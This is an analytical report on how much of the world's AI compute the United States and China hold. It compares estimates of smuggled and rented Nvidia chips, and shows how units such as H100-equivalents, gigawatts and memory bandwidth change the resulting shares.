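The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses Epoch AI's cluster dataset but treats China separately. The monthly Chinese figures in its chart end in December 2024, followed by a single point for July 2025, which the notes describe as a lower bound based on verified systems. That month the dataset listed 1,401 EFLOPS in the United States, 359 in China, 85 in the European Union and 197 elsewhere, giving China 18% of the total. The staff left China out of their chart of planned capacity because they had too little information. This was better than including only the few known projects, which would have made China's plans look negligible.

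The dataset gives a lower bound on China's compute but not on its share, because it covers only 10–20% of compute worldwide and misses most American compute as well. China's 359 EFLOPS in the dataset is 46% of the ministry's total for June 2025. If that official total is roughly right, the dataset covers China much better than it covers other countries, and China's true share was about 4–8%. Pilz and colleagues had found much lower coverage of China in their cleaned list, so the Federal Reserve may have kept some systems that they left out.

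The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) report *Measuring Domestic Public Cloud Compute Availability for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts the cloud regions in each country that offer AI chips to the public, much as Lehdonvirta and colleagues did. The count shows whether a company could rent AI chips in its own country, and governments can check it against the providers' websites. Like the earlier census, it omits private clusters and does not measure how much compute each region has.

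### Level, trend or neither

A source can show roughly how much compute a country has but be useless for tracking changes in that amount, or the other way round.

| Source | US share | China share | Fit for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ministry's totals | None given | About 4–8% (end of 2025, with Epoch AI's world total) | Rough level since 2025; not trend, until the ministry explains its jumps |
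| CAICT's AI compute shares | 43% (2023) | 33% (2023) | Direction of the trend up to 2023; not level |
| TOP500 capacity | Not separated from other high-income countries | At most 3% (June 2025) | Neither |
| Number of data centres | 57% of 15 countries (2025) | 5% of 15 countries (2025) | Neither |
| Data-centre electricity | 45% (2024) | 25% (2024) | Neither, unless the data separate AI from other uses |
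| Federal Reserve's cluster totals | 69% (July 2025) | 18% (July 2025) | Rough level for the United States; not trend for China |
| OECD's cloud regions | No share of compute | No share of compute | Neither; shows where customers can rent AI chips |

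## Estimates of smuggled chips and of computing rented abroad

Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is counted under other countries in the chip accounts. Smugglers take Nvidia chips into China in breach of American export controls, and data centres elsewhere rent chips to Chinese customers over the internet. Smuggled chips should count towards China's share by location, and usually by ownership, while rented chips should count only towards its share by use. Nobody keeps a full record of either, so researchers extrapolate from known cases.

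### Chips diverted from lawful trade

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how much compute smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips have to leave lawful trade and then find a buyer in China, so the paper estimates the flow separately at each stage.

Allegations of diversion collected from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025 cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), excluding attempts that had clearly failed. Two cases account for 89% of that compute. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, which Epoch AI converts to 141,000 H100e. In the other, press reports say that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried the company's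 sites. The missing 50,000 chips would amount to about 111,000 H100e.

Neither number is a count of chips in China. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states that servers worth $510 million arrived there, though other passages suggest that at least half of the $2.5 billion worth did. The gap in Megaspeed's inventory doesn't show where the missing chips went. Epoch AI therefore assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro hardware reached China, and allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also applies a general discount because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations.

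The model then has to allow for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

*smuggled compute = alleged compute × part that really reached China ÷ detection rate*

Epoch AI's central guess for the detection rate is 25%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, although a footnote gives the upper end as 60%. The guess draws on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion cases and 33% of corporate fraud cases are detected. Epoch AI assumes a higher rate than for some other illicit trade because catching repeat offenders also exposes their earlier shipments.

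The diversion-side estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. If investigators detect 25% of smuggled chips, the median corresponds to roughly 130,000 H100e that were both detected and actually delivered, less than half of the alleged total. The same 130,000 would imply 1.3 million smuggled H100e at a detection rate of 10%, and about 165,000 at 80%. Nobody has measured the detection rate, and uncertainty about it could account for nearly the whole width of the range.

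### Chips resold in China

Epoch AI estimates the resale side by multiplying the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. It took this method from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Selling these chips is legal within China, so vendors advertise and talk to reporters. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in July 2024, and the New York Times found a similar number the next month.

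For 2024, the model assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips per vendor, which gives about 117,000 chips. The model then adds chips that companies bring in for themselves without a vendor. The central guess is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through vendors, which raises the total to about 143,000.

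The estimated number of vendors is fairly well supported, because two newspapers counted them independently. Sales per vendor are much less certain. Some sellers told reporters they handled a few dozen chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. A few very large sellers could account for most of the trade, so the model's upper limit for April to July 2025 is higher to allow for them. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of chips entered China illegally in those months, while American restrictions blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market.

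The median resale estimate is about 700,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI ran Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with random values for each uncertain input, and averaged the resale and diversion results, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The combined median is closer to the resale figure, even though diversion had more weight, because both estimates have a long tail of very high values. Suppose two independent estimates are each equally likely to be 300,000, 600,000 or 1.5 million. The median of each is 600,000, but the median of their average is 900,000, because one high value is enough to pull the average up. Averaging also makes extreme results rarer. In this example, the chance of getting 1.5 million falls from one in three for each estimate to one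 in nine for their average.

The bottom of the combined range, 290,000, is above the bottom of the range on either side. This narrowing is justified only if the errors on the two sides are largely independent. But several cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, and Epoch AI could not tell how far the Supermicro shipments overlapped with the sales the Financial Times described, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

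### Three estimates that share evidence

Grunewald and Fist had estimated smuggling for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended their estimate to 2025 in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count every chip available to Chinese companies. Converted to H100e, the medians and 90% ranges are:

| | Smuggled in 2024 | Smuggled in 2025 | Both years |
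|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | No estimate | No estimate |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The similar medians are only weak confirmation, because the three estimates share data and methods. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from Grunewald and Fist and used a similar simulation for 2025. It also treated all 140,000 of Grunewald and Fist's chips as H100s, although about a third were weaker A100s in their model, so its total is slightly too high even on its own assumptions. Epoch AI used Grunewald and Fist's method and many of their numbers for the resale side. Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Financial Times report and the Supermicro case for 2025. The diversion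 side of Epoch AI's model is the most independent part of the three estimates, but it depends heavily on two cases.

A single piece of news can change these estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 H100e to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist estimated a 50% chance that smugglers would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024. Their later estimate for that year was 11 times that many chips.

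Grunewald and Fist also looked for chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. This supports the order of magnitude, but sellers can exaggerate, and several may list the same chips. Grunewald and Fist called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

Researchers can document only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Southeast Asian trade data. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. At $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, that is about 450 to 540 chips. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in a little over six months. C4ADS considers these counts almost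 certainly too low, since they include only chips named in the documents.

### The Malaysian trade gap

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't rely on indictments or vendors. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded about $3.2 billion more in server imports from Malaysia than Malaysia recorded in exports to China. Juniewicz treated this gap as a possible sign of smuggling. The gap would equal 107,000 to 128,000 H100e at $25,000 to $30,000 per H100, or about 180,000 H100e at the ratio of compute to dollars in the Supermicro case, where half the chips were newer B200s. The Malaysian route alone could then account for 16% to 27% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

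The gap could also have innocent explanations. An importing country usually records where goods were made, while an exporting country records their expected destination. Servers assembled in Malaysia and resold through Singapore could therefore appear in China's statistics as imports from Malaysia without appearing in Malaysia's as exports to China. Customs values also do not show which chips the servers contained, and some may have held chips that China could lawfully buy.

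Malaysia's imports are just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* cites Taiwanese figures showing that exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Smugglers may have taken some of these machines to China, but Malaysia was also building many data centres, and buyers were hurrying to get chips before new American rules took effect. Chinese customers could also have used machines that stayed in Malaysia.

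### What smuggling does to China's share

Chinese companies had about 1.2 million H100e from lawful imports and domestic production at the end of 2025, out of a world total of about 20 million, or 6%. The world total already includes smuggled chips, so the correction only moves them from other owners to Chinese ones:

*China's share = (lawful and domestic compute + smuggled compute) ÷ world total*

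| Smuggled compute (H100e) | China's compute (H100e) | China's share | Lead of the five American hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 million | 6% | 12 to 1 |
| 290,000 | 1.49 million | 7% | 10 to 1 |
| 660,000 | 1.86 million | 9% | 8 to 1 |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% | 5 to 1 |

The last column assumes that no smuggled chips came from the 71% of world compute that Epoch AI assigns to those five companies. This assumption is reasonable because the known cases involve distributors and smaller cloud companies.

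In Epoch AI's median estimate, smuggled chips provide only about 3% of the world's compute, comparable to what the American developer xAI had at the time, but about 35% of China's. At the top of the range, they would provide more than half of China's compute. The United States is far ahead in every row. The correction for smuggling applies to the ownership data. Adding smuggled chips to the 10% share by location could count some chips twice, because that estimate may already include some of them.

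The correction has a larger effect on the trend. Without smuggled chips, China's share by ownership fell from about 10% in early 2024 to about 6% at the end of 2025. With smuggled chips included at both dates, it fell only from about 11% to about 9%. The 11% figure includes about 29,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the 18% of its 2024 estimate that Epoch AI assigns to the first quarter. If smuggling was near the top of the range throughout, the share hardly changed. Much of the apparent fall in China's share is therefore due to growth in smuggling, which the ownership data leave out.

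In *No Red Flags*, a newer article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel, Sherman and colleagues (2026) claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At the 1,180 H100e per megawatt of Colossus 2, that would be about 1.8 million H100e, above the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips. Older chips provide less compute per megawatt, so the true figure could be well below 1.8 million.

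The share depends as much on when the chips arrived as on the conversion. If all 1.8 million H100e had arrived by the end of 2025, they would have made up 9% of the world's stock. If they arrived by December 2026, when the stock was probably a little over 50 million, the share would be about 3.5%, almost the same as Epoch AI's median a year earlier. A total in dollars is even harder to convert, because the result depends on the mix of chips and any reseller's markup. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary on the website ChinaTechNews.com, mentions $10 billion of restricted chips in Chinese hands, which would be about 560,000 H100e at the Supermicro ratio.

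### Chips that Chinese companies rent

Estimates of rented compute are even less certain, because cloud companies do not publish their customers' usage and the chips never cross China's border. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower and an upper bound.

For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 and removed sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips, which left about 16 million. Removing the compute that cloud companies had set aside for leading American developers left 11 million. King then looked more closely at Nvidia's smaller customers and reduced this to about 9 million. The lower bound, 670,000 H100e, comes from rental deals that journalists and companies have reported.

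The upper bound is high because little can be ruled out. Chinese companies would reach 9 million only by renting every chip on the open market. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. Any unreported deals would raise it.

ChinaTalk estimated rented compute at about 1.03 million H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigned a range to each known or reported group of data centres, then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty comes from a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, connected with the Chinese company ByteDance and the American company Oracle. ChinaTalk also asked four large American cloud providers what proportion of their compute served companies based in China, and none would say.

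Rented chips, like smuggled ones, are already in the world total, so reassigning them to China changes national shares but not the total. Adding the rented compute, between 670,000 and 1.03 million H100e, to the 1.86 million H100e inside China gives a Chinese share by use of about 13% to 14% at the end of 2025. This assumes that Chinese companies use all the compute in China. Using the low ends of the ranges for both smuggling and renting gives 10%, and the high ends give 23%.

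ChinaTalk's own total is 2.8 million H100e, or 14% of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million:

| Source of compute | H100e |
|---|---|
| Lawful purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 |

ChinaTalk's figure for Chinese designers includes about 200,000 H100e from companies other than Huawei. Without rented chips, its total is 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's compute. That matches Epoch AI's median, but ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's figures for sales of Nvidia and Huawei chips, so the two estimates are only partly independent.

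### Working back from demand

A companion article by Nick Corvino in ChinaTalk approached the total from the other direction and also arrived at 2.8 million H100e. Corvino estimated how much compute China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and surveillance would need, and got 237,000 H100e running continuously. Assuming that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, China would need 431,000 of them. Training would need another 128,000, making a little under 560,000 in all. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China had bought were in use at any moment and divided by that:

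*558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million*

A rate of 10% would give 5.6 million, and a rate of 30% would give 1.9 million. Someone who already knew the result of the supply count could therefore choose a plausible rate that reproduced it, although Corvino and his colleague say they did not exchange numbers until both had finished.

Another problem is that the 558,000 already includes chips that are idle part of the time, because an earlier step divided by 55%. If 20% is the proportion of chips working at any moment, the calculation should divide only the number of chips at work by 20%. Those are the 237,000 serving users and a yearly average of about 34,000 used for training, which gives a total of 1.4 million instead of 2.8 million. The supply count also includes rented chips, while the demand count refers to chips that China has bought. The agreement between the two totals therefore adds little confidence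 to either.

### A comparison by location and by use

In a report published in December 2026, Pilz and Khan projected that the United States would end the year with about 11 times as much AI compute as China by location and 8.1 times as much by use. They projected that about a third of the compute available to Chinese companies would be outside China.

These three results are consistent only if American companies also use more compute than the United States hosts. Suppose China hosts 1 unit and the United States 11. If Chinese companies use all the compute in China and a third of their total is abroad, they use 1.5 units. For an 8.1 to 1 lead, American companies must then use about 12.2 units, 10% more than the United States hosts. Without that extra compute, Chinese renting would have cut the American lead to 7.3 to 1.

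Measuring by use instead of location reduces the American lead by about a quarter. Pilz and Khan also compared the five largest AI developers on each side and found an American lead of about 10 to 1, with an 80% range of 6 to 18. This comparison is more relevant to who can train the best models, since a country's total includes chips that do other work. But the range includes both national ratios, so it does not show that the American lead is larger among leading developers than among all companies. The report separately compares memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can fetch stored data.

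The 11 to 1 ratio and the 7 to 1 ratio in Epoch AI's imports data come from different methods, so the difference between them is not evidence that the American lead grew. The imports data cover deliveries since 2022, while Pilz and Khan projected a stock for a single date.

### Whether rented compute counts as national power

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia needs the owner to keep the service running, the Malaysian government to permit the rental, and the United States to keep supplying the owner with chips.

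The United States has begun to use its part of this control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said that its remote-access rule of November 2026 should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule's threshold for "significant" compute is 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed, and applies to the combined compute of linked data centres. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million of these units with roughly 50,000 H100s, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

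That threshold is far below the rental estimates. To keep 1.03 million H100e under it, Chinese companies would have to spread their rentals over about 1,350 unconnected data centres. The rule gives existing services 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". This puts pressure on owners who want more chips, but it doesn't stop owners using the chips they already have, so those with no plans to expand have less to lose. The law firm Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's statements about earlier deals could be challenged, and bills on remote access are pending in Congress.

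How far the United States will go also depends on its relations with China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes one course in which Washington enforces its controls firmly and another in which it uses them to bargain, and considers something in between more likely. Forecasts of the share of compute that China uses therefore depend partly on assumptions about American policy.

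Pilz and Khan put the American lead over China at 8.1 to 1 when compute is counted by who uses it. The lead would rise to about 12 to 1 if Chinese companies lost all their foreign compute and American companies kept theirs. If American companies also lost their foreign compute, the lead would be 11 to 1, the same as when compute is counted by location. These two figures are better than 8.1 to 1 for studying what each side could do in a serious conflict, but they still assume that no one destroys data centres and that each government can direct the chips on its territory.

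Some measures of power should still include rented chips, because models trained on them can remain useful after the lease ends. A company that rents a cluster for three months to train a model can copy the finished weights to China and keep using them, so losing access puts only its next training run at risk. If a company rents chips to answer customers' questions, its service stops as soon as access ends, unless it can move the work to other machines. Past rentals for training may therefore have strengthened China permanently, while current rentals for serving users give it much less security.

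ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use chips abroad for large-scale training, because data takes time to travel between countries. That delay would hamper a training run split between chips in China and Malaysia. It matters much less if the whole run takes place in one data centre, since the developer only needs to send the data beforehand and fetch the weights afterwards. Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

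Smuggled chips are harder to cut off than rented ones, because the United States can't recall them and no foreign data center owner can end their use. But Nvidia won't service a smuggled cluster, and vendors who sell a few hundred chips at a time are a poor source for a company that needs tens of thousands in one place. Rented clusters in Southeast Asia offer new chips in large numbers, with professional support. Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e and King's estimate of 670,000 rented H100e are therefore similar in size, but they describe computing that differs in how useful it is and how easily access to it could be lost.

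American control over the compute that Chinese companies rent is itself a source of power, but national shares based on who uses the compute don't include it for either country. While the leases continue, the United States can influence these companies by threatening to end them. Ending the leases would use up some of that influence and give the companies another reason to buy Chinese chips.

Some computing that helps China doesn't appear in its share by use. Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, point out that American companies run Chinese models for their own customers on American chips. At least 16 providers based outside China offer the latest model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The provider is the user of the chips, so a share by use counts this computing toward the provider's country. Feldgoise and colleagues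 argue that running the models this way still spreads Chinese technology and earns money for Chinese developers. Ending China's leases would not stop the practice, because the companies renting the chips are not Chinese.

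## How the choice of unit changes the result

An H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit of arithmetic speed under ideal conditions. The work a chip does in practice also depends on its memory, its links to other chips, its software and how much of the time it is in use. Chinese and American companies use different mixes of chips, so China's share depends on which quantity an analyst adds up.

### What peak speed leaves out

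Even a chip's peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but some chips are no faster at 8 bits. A chip with the 16-bit speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C and no faster 8-bit mode would count as 0.76 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.38 at 8 bits.

Memory size determines how large a model fits on a chip, and memory bandwidth determines how quickly the chip can fetch the model's weights. Link speed is how fast chips exchange data. The table gives each quantity as a multiple of the H100's. The figures for the Ascend and the two newest Nvidia chips come from *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and the rest come from Nvidia's specifications.

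| Chip | 16-bit speed | Memory size | Memory bandwidth | Link speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H800 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 1.6 | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The first three chips are variants of the H100. American export controls in 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the H800. In 2023 the government dropped the link-speed test and tightened the limit on arithmetic speed. Nvidia then made the H20, which CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls a degraded H200, with slow arithmetic but plenty of memory. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes the H200 as essentially a memory-heavy H100. A count in H100e gives the H800 and the H200 the same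 weight and gives the H20 very little.

Software affects how close a chip comes to its rated speed. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70–75% of their rated speed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the 910C performed at about 60% of the level of an H100. Blablová and Rahman apply that 60% to the H100's rated speed, which implies that the 910C reaches about 80% of its own rating. If DeepSeek meant 60% of the speed an H100 achieves in practice, the 910C reaches only about 58% of its rating. At 58%, a Chinese share of 10% by rated speed would be about 8% by achieved speed, assuming that every chip in China were a 910C and every other chip an H100.

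Nvidia has refined its programming tools, CUDA, for more than fifteen years. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2019, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation. Huawei has sent engineers to large customers to help them move their code. A chip's specifications don't reflect these difficulties or the hours it spends idle.

### Training and running models

Training depends mainly on how fast chips do arithmetic and how fast the links between them carry data. Each chip processes data in large batches, so it can use each weight many times after fetching it. A large training run spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must repeatedly combine their results, so slow links leave chips idle.

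Running a model puts more strain on memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights again. Take a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, serving one user on one H100:

*time to read the weights = 70 GB ÷ 3,300 GB per second ≈ 21 milliseconds*

*time for the arithmetic = 140 billion operations ÷ 989 trillion per second ≈ 0.14 milliseconds*

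The H100 spends more than 99% of its time waiting for memory. Reading the weights would take an Ascend 910C about 22 milliseconds and an H20 about 18. The H20 is therefore the fastest of the three for this job, although it has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

Companies reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, because one reading of the weights can then produce a token for each of them. Arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 150 simultaneous users on the H100 and about 18 on the H20, and beyond about 18 users the H100 pulls ahead. Memory size also matters, because the chip has to store working data for every conversation. Reading a user's question is more like training, since the chip can process all the words together.

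No single conversion rate between an H20 and an H100 is correct. The Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to run models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. By Blablová and Rahman's count, more than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

### Counting by number, electricity and memory

China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but about 10% of AI compute by speed, as 何 reported from Epoch AI's imports data. Comparing the two shares shows how fast the average chip in China is relative to the average chip elsewhere:

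*relative speed per chip = (10 ÷ 90) ÷ (18 ÷ 82) ≈ 0.5*

The average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes the difference to China's reliance on weaker chip models and to export controls.

Electricity also gives China a larger share. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures compute in gigawatts. China then has 11.5% of the world total, against about 5% in H100e. The same calculation gives Chinese-owned chips about 40% as much compute per watt as everyone else's:

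*relative speed per watt = (5 ÷ 95) ÷ (11.5 ÷ 88.5) ≈ 0.4*

That is also the ratio between Huawei's Horinger site and Colossus 2, although both comparisons rely on rated speeds. Europe 2031 acknowledges that gigawatts overstate China's share. It uses them because governments have to plan electricity grids, and because its main comparison is between Europe and the United States, which use the same hardware. Those reasons suit its purpose, but a reader interested in China needs the 5% figure, which appears only in a footnote.

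The gap also narrows when compute is measured by memory bandwidth. Pilz and Khan put the lead of the five largest American developers over the five largest Chinese ones at 10 to 1 by speed, and it falls to 6.2 to 1 by bandwidth. The Chinese developers therefore have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth for each unit of speed (10 ÷ 6.2). Chips such as the H20 and the 910C would produce this difference. The bandwidth ratio is a better guide to how many users each side could serve when memory is the bottleneck, and the speed ratio is a better guide to how much training each could do.

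Neither ratio describes a whole country. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Estimates of chip smuggling are hard to compare because they come in different units. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk's median for those years was 452,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), so someone may have reported H100-equivalents as chips. If all 450,000 chips were B200s, they would amount to over a million H100e.

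The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues reported in China could likewise refer to the rated power of the chips or the total power of the data centres that house them. Epoch AI notes that a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips. If the chips were all H100s, which draw 700 watts each, 1.5 gigawatts of chip power would mean about 2.1 million chips, while 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre power would mean about 1.1 million.

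### China's intake in 2026

One 2026 estimate counted the AI chips China acquires in a year as equivalent to 320,000 B300s for training models, and the same chips as equivalent to 670,000 for running them. An H200 has about 40% of a B300's speed but 60% of its memory bandwidth, so it counts for 1.5 times as much when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck as when speed is. For an H20 the factor is about eight. A mixture of such chips could easily count for twice as much for running models as for training them.

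The two numbers need to be divided by different world totals. Measured by speed, 320,000 B300s are about 800,000 H100e, or 2.5% of the roughly 32 million H100e that the world would add in 2026 if sales grew 2.5-fold. Calculating a share from the 670,000 figure would require a world total that also weights every other country's chips for running models.

Counting chips that never arrive can distort an estimate of national compute share more than the choice of unit does. American officials approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". In November 2026, Grunewald estimated in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 H200s had entered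 mainland China under the new policy. Crawford cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained roughly 10,000 each, which fits that estimate.

If all the licensed chips were H200s, they would equal about 350,000 B300-equivalents by speed or 530,000 by memory bandwidth. The 40,000 chips that arrived equal about 16,000 by speed or 24,000 by memory bandwidth. Using memory bandwidth instead of speed raises the result by about half, whereas counting licensed chips instead of those that arrived raises it about 22-fold.

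Smuggling and renting are the other main routes to foreign chips. Grunewald thinks that together they probably provide almost half of China's AI compute, so a total that counts only licensed chips and domestic production would leave out much of it.

### The main estimates compared

| Source | Date | United States | China | Unit | What it counts | Assigned by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | 2023 | 43% | 33% | 32-bit speed | Six years of server shipments | Location |
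| Pilz and colleagues | March 2025 | 75% | 15% | 16-bit speed | Listed stock | Location |
| Federal Reserve | July 2025 | 69% | 18% | 16-bit speed | Listed stock | Location |
| Chinese ministry, with Epoch AI's world total | End of 2025 | Not given | About 4–8% | Speed, format unclear | Installed stock | Location |
| Epoch AI, imports | Since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | H100e | Cumulative deliveries | Location |
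| 何, from Epoch AI | Since 2022 | Not given | About 18% | Number of chips | Cumulative deliveries | Location |
| 何, from Epoch AI | First half of 2026 | 78% | Not given | Speed | Additions | Location |
| Epoch AI, owners | End of 2025 | At least 71% | Just over 5% | H100e | Stock, without smuggled chips | Ownership |
| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI | About the end of 2025 | Not given | 11.5% | Gigawatts | Stock, without smuggled chips | Ownership |
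| ChinaTalk, with Epoch AI's world total | End of 2025 | Not given | 14% | H100e | Stock, with smuggled and rented chips | Use |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026, projected | 11 times China's | Not given | Speed | Stock | Location |
| Pilz and Khan | End of 2026, projected | 8.1 times China's | Not given | Speed | Stock | Use |

Analysts who publish different national shares may disagree about facts or about definitions. A disagreement about facts would disappear if they had the same complete record of every AI chip, including its model, location, owner and user. If they would still publish different shares with that record, they disagree about definitions.

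China's share is 18% by number and 10% by speed, and these figures differ only because they measure different things. The same is true of its 5% share in H100 equivalents and its 11.5% share in gigawatts. Pilz and Khan's two national ratios differ because Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Better data could change all of these numbers, but it would not make the two numbers in each pair equal.

ChinaTalk's 14% and the 5% in the ownership data differ partly in what they count and partly in their estimates of the facts. Whether to include smuggled and rented chips is a matter of definition, while the number of those chips, Huawei's output and the real speed of Huawei's chips are questions of fact.

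Pilz and colleagues found a 15% share for China, compared with 10% in the imports data. Most of this gap disappears when both shares are measured in H100e, because China's share of the list Pilz and colleagues used is then at most 11%. The two sources still differ in dates and coverage.

CAICT's 33% is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. Its unit and time window are matters of definition, but a complete record would show whether its assumed server speeds were right and how many of the servers were working.

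A ratio is hard to compare with others when its basis isn't stated. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, put the American lead at 9 to 1 in October 2026. Two weeks later, Freedom Frequency's *America and China* put it at roughly 7 to 1, in a sentence that gives no unit, date or basis. The lead did not necessarily shrink, since estimates by location and by use already range between about 7 to 1 and 11 to 1.

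### Findings that hold in every unit

The United States is ahead of China in every estimate that covers both countries, and no unit discussed here comes close to reversing the order. Measuring by electricity instead of speed raises China's compute relative to everyone else's about 2.5-fold, counting chips doubles it, and using memory bandwidth raises it 1.6-fold among the leading developers. These are alternative measures, so their effects don't compound. For China to match the United States when compute is counted by location, the unit would have to make each of its chips count for about seven times as much relative to American ones.

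China's share of AI compute by speed is also below a quarter in every estimate for 2025, even using the high ends of the ranges for smuggling and renting. Domestic production is unlikely to change this soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if every Huawei chip were worth twice its rated speed, the figure would be less than 8%.

The size of the lead depends on the unit and definition used. Estimates for 2025 range from about 4 to 1 in the Federal Reserve's list to at least 13 to 1 in the ownership data. Whether China has more or less than a tenth of world compute also depends on the definition. It is even less certain whether the lead is growing, because that depends on how fast smuggling grew.

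### What a published share should disclose

*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, states that the United States "controls" about 75% of frontier AI compute and puts China's share at 15%, citing Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve for "2025-26 estimates". Pilz and colleagues found the same shares for March 2025. If their study is the source, the newsletter omits that the figures describe where machines were, not who controlled them, and that they come from a list covering 10–20% of world capacity.

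A usable statement of a country's share fits in one sentence: "At the end of 2025, companies based in China owned just over 5% of the world's installed AI compute, measured by peak speed in H100-equivalents and excluding smuggled and rented chips." This includes the date, the basis (ownership), the unit and the main exclusions, and makes clear that the figure is a stock rather than a flow. The publisher should add a range, the number format used to measure speed, the chip designers covered, and whether chips in storage are counted.

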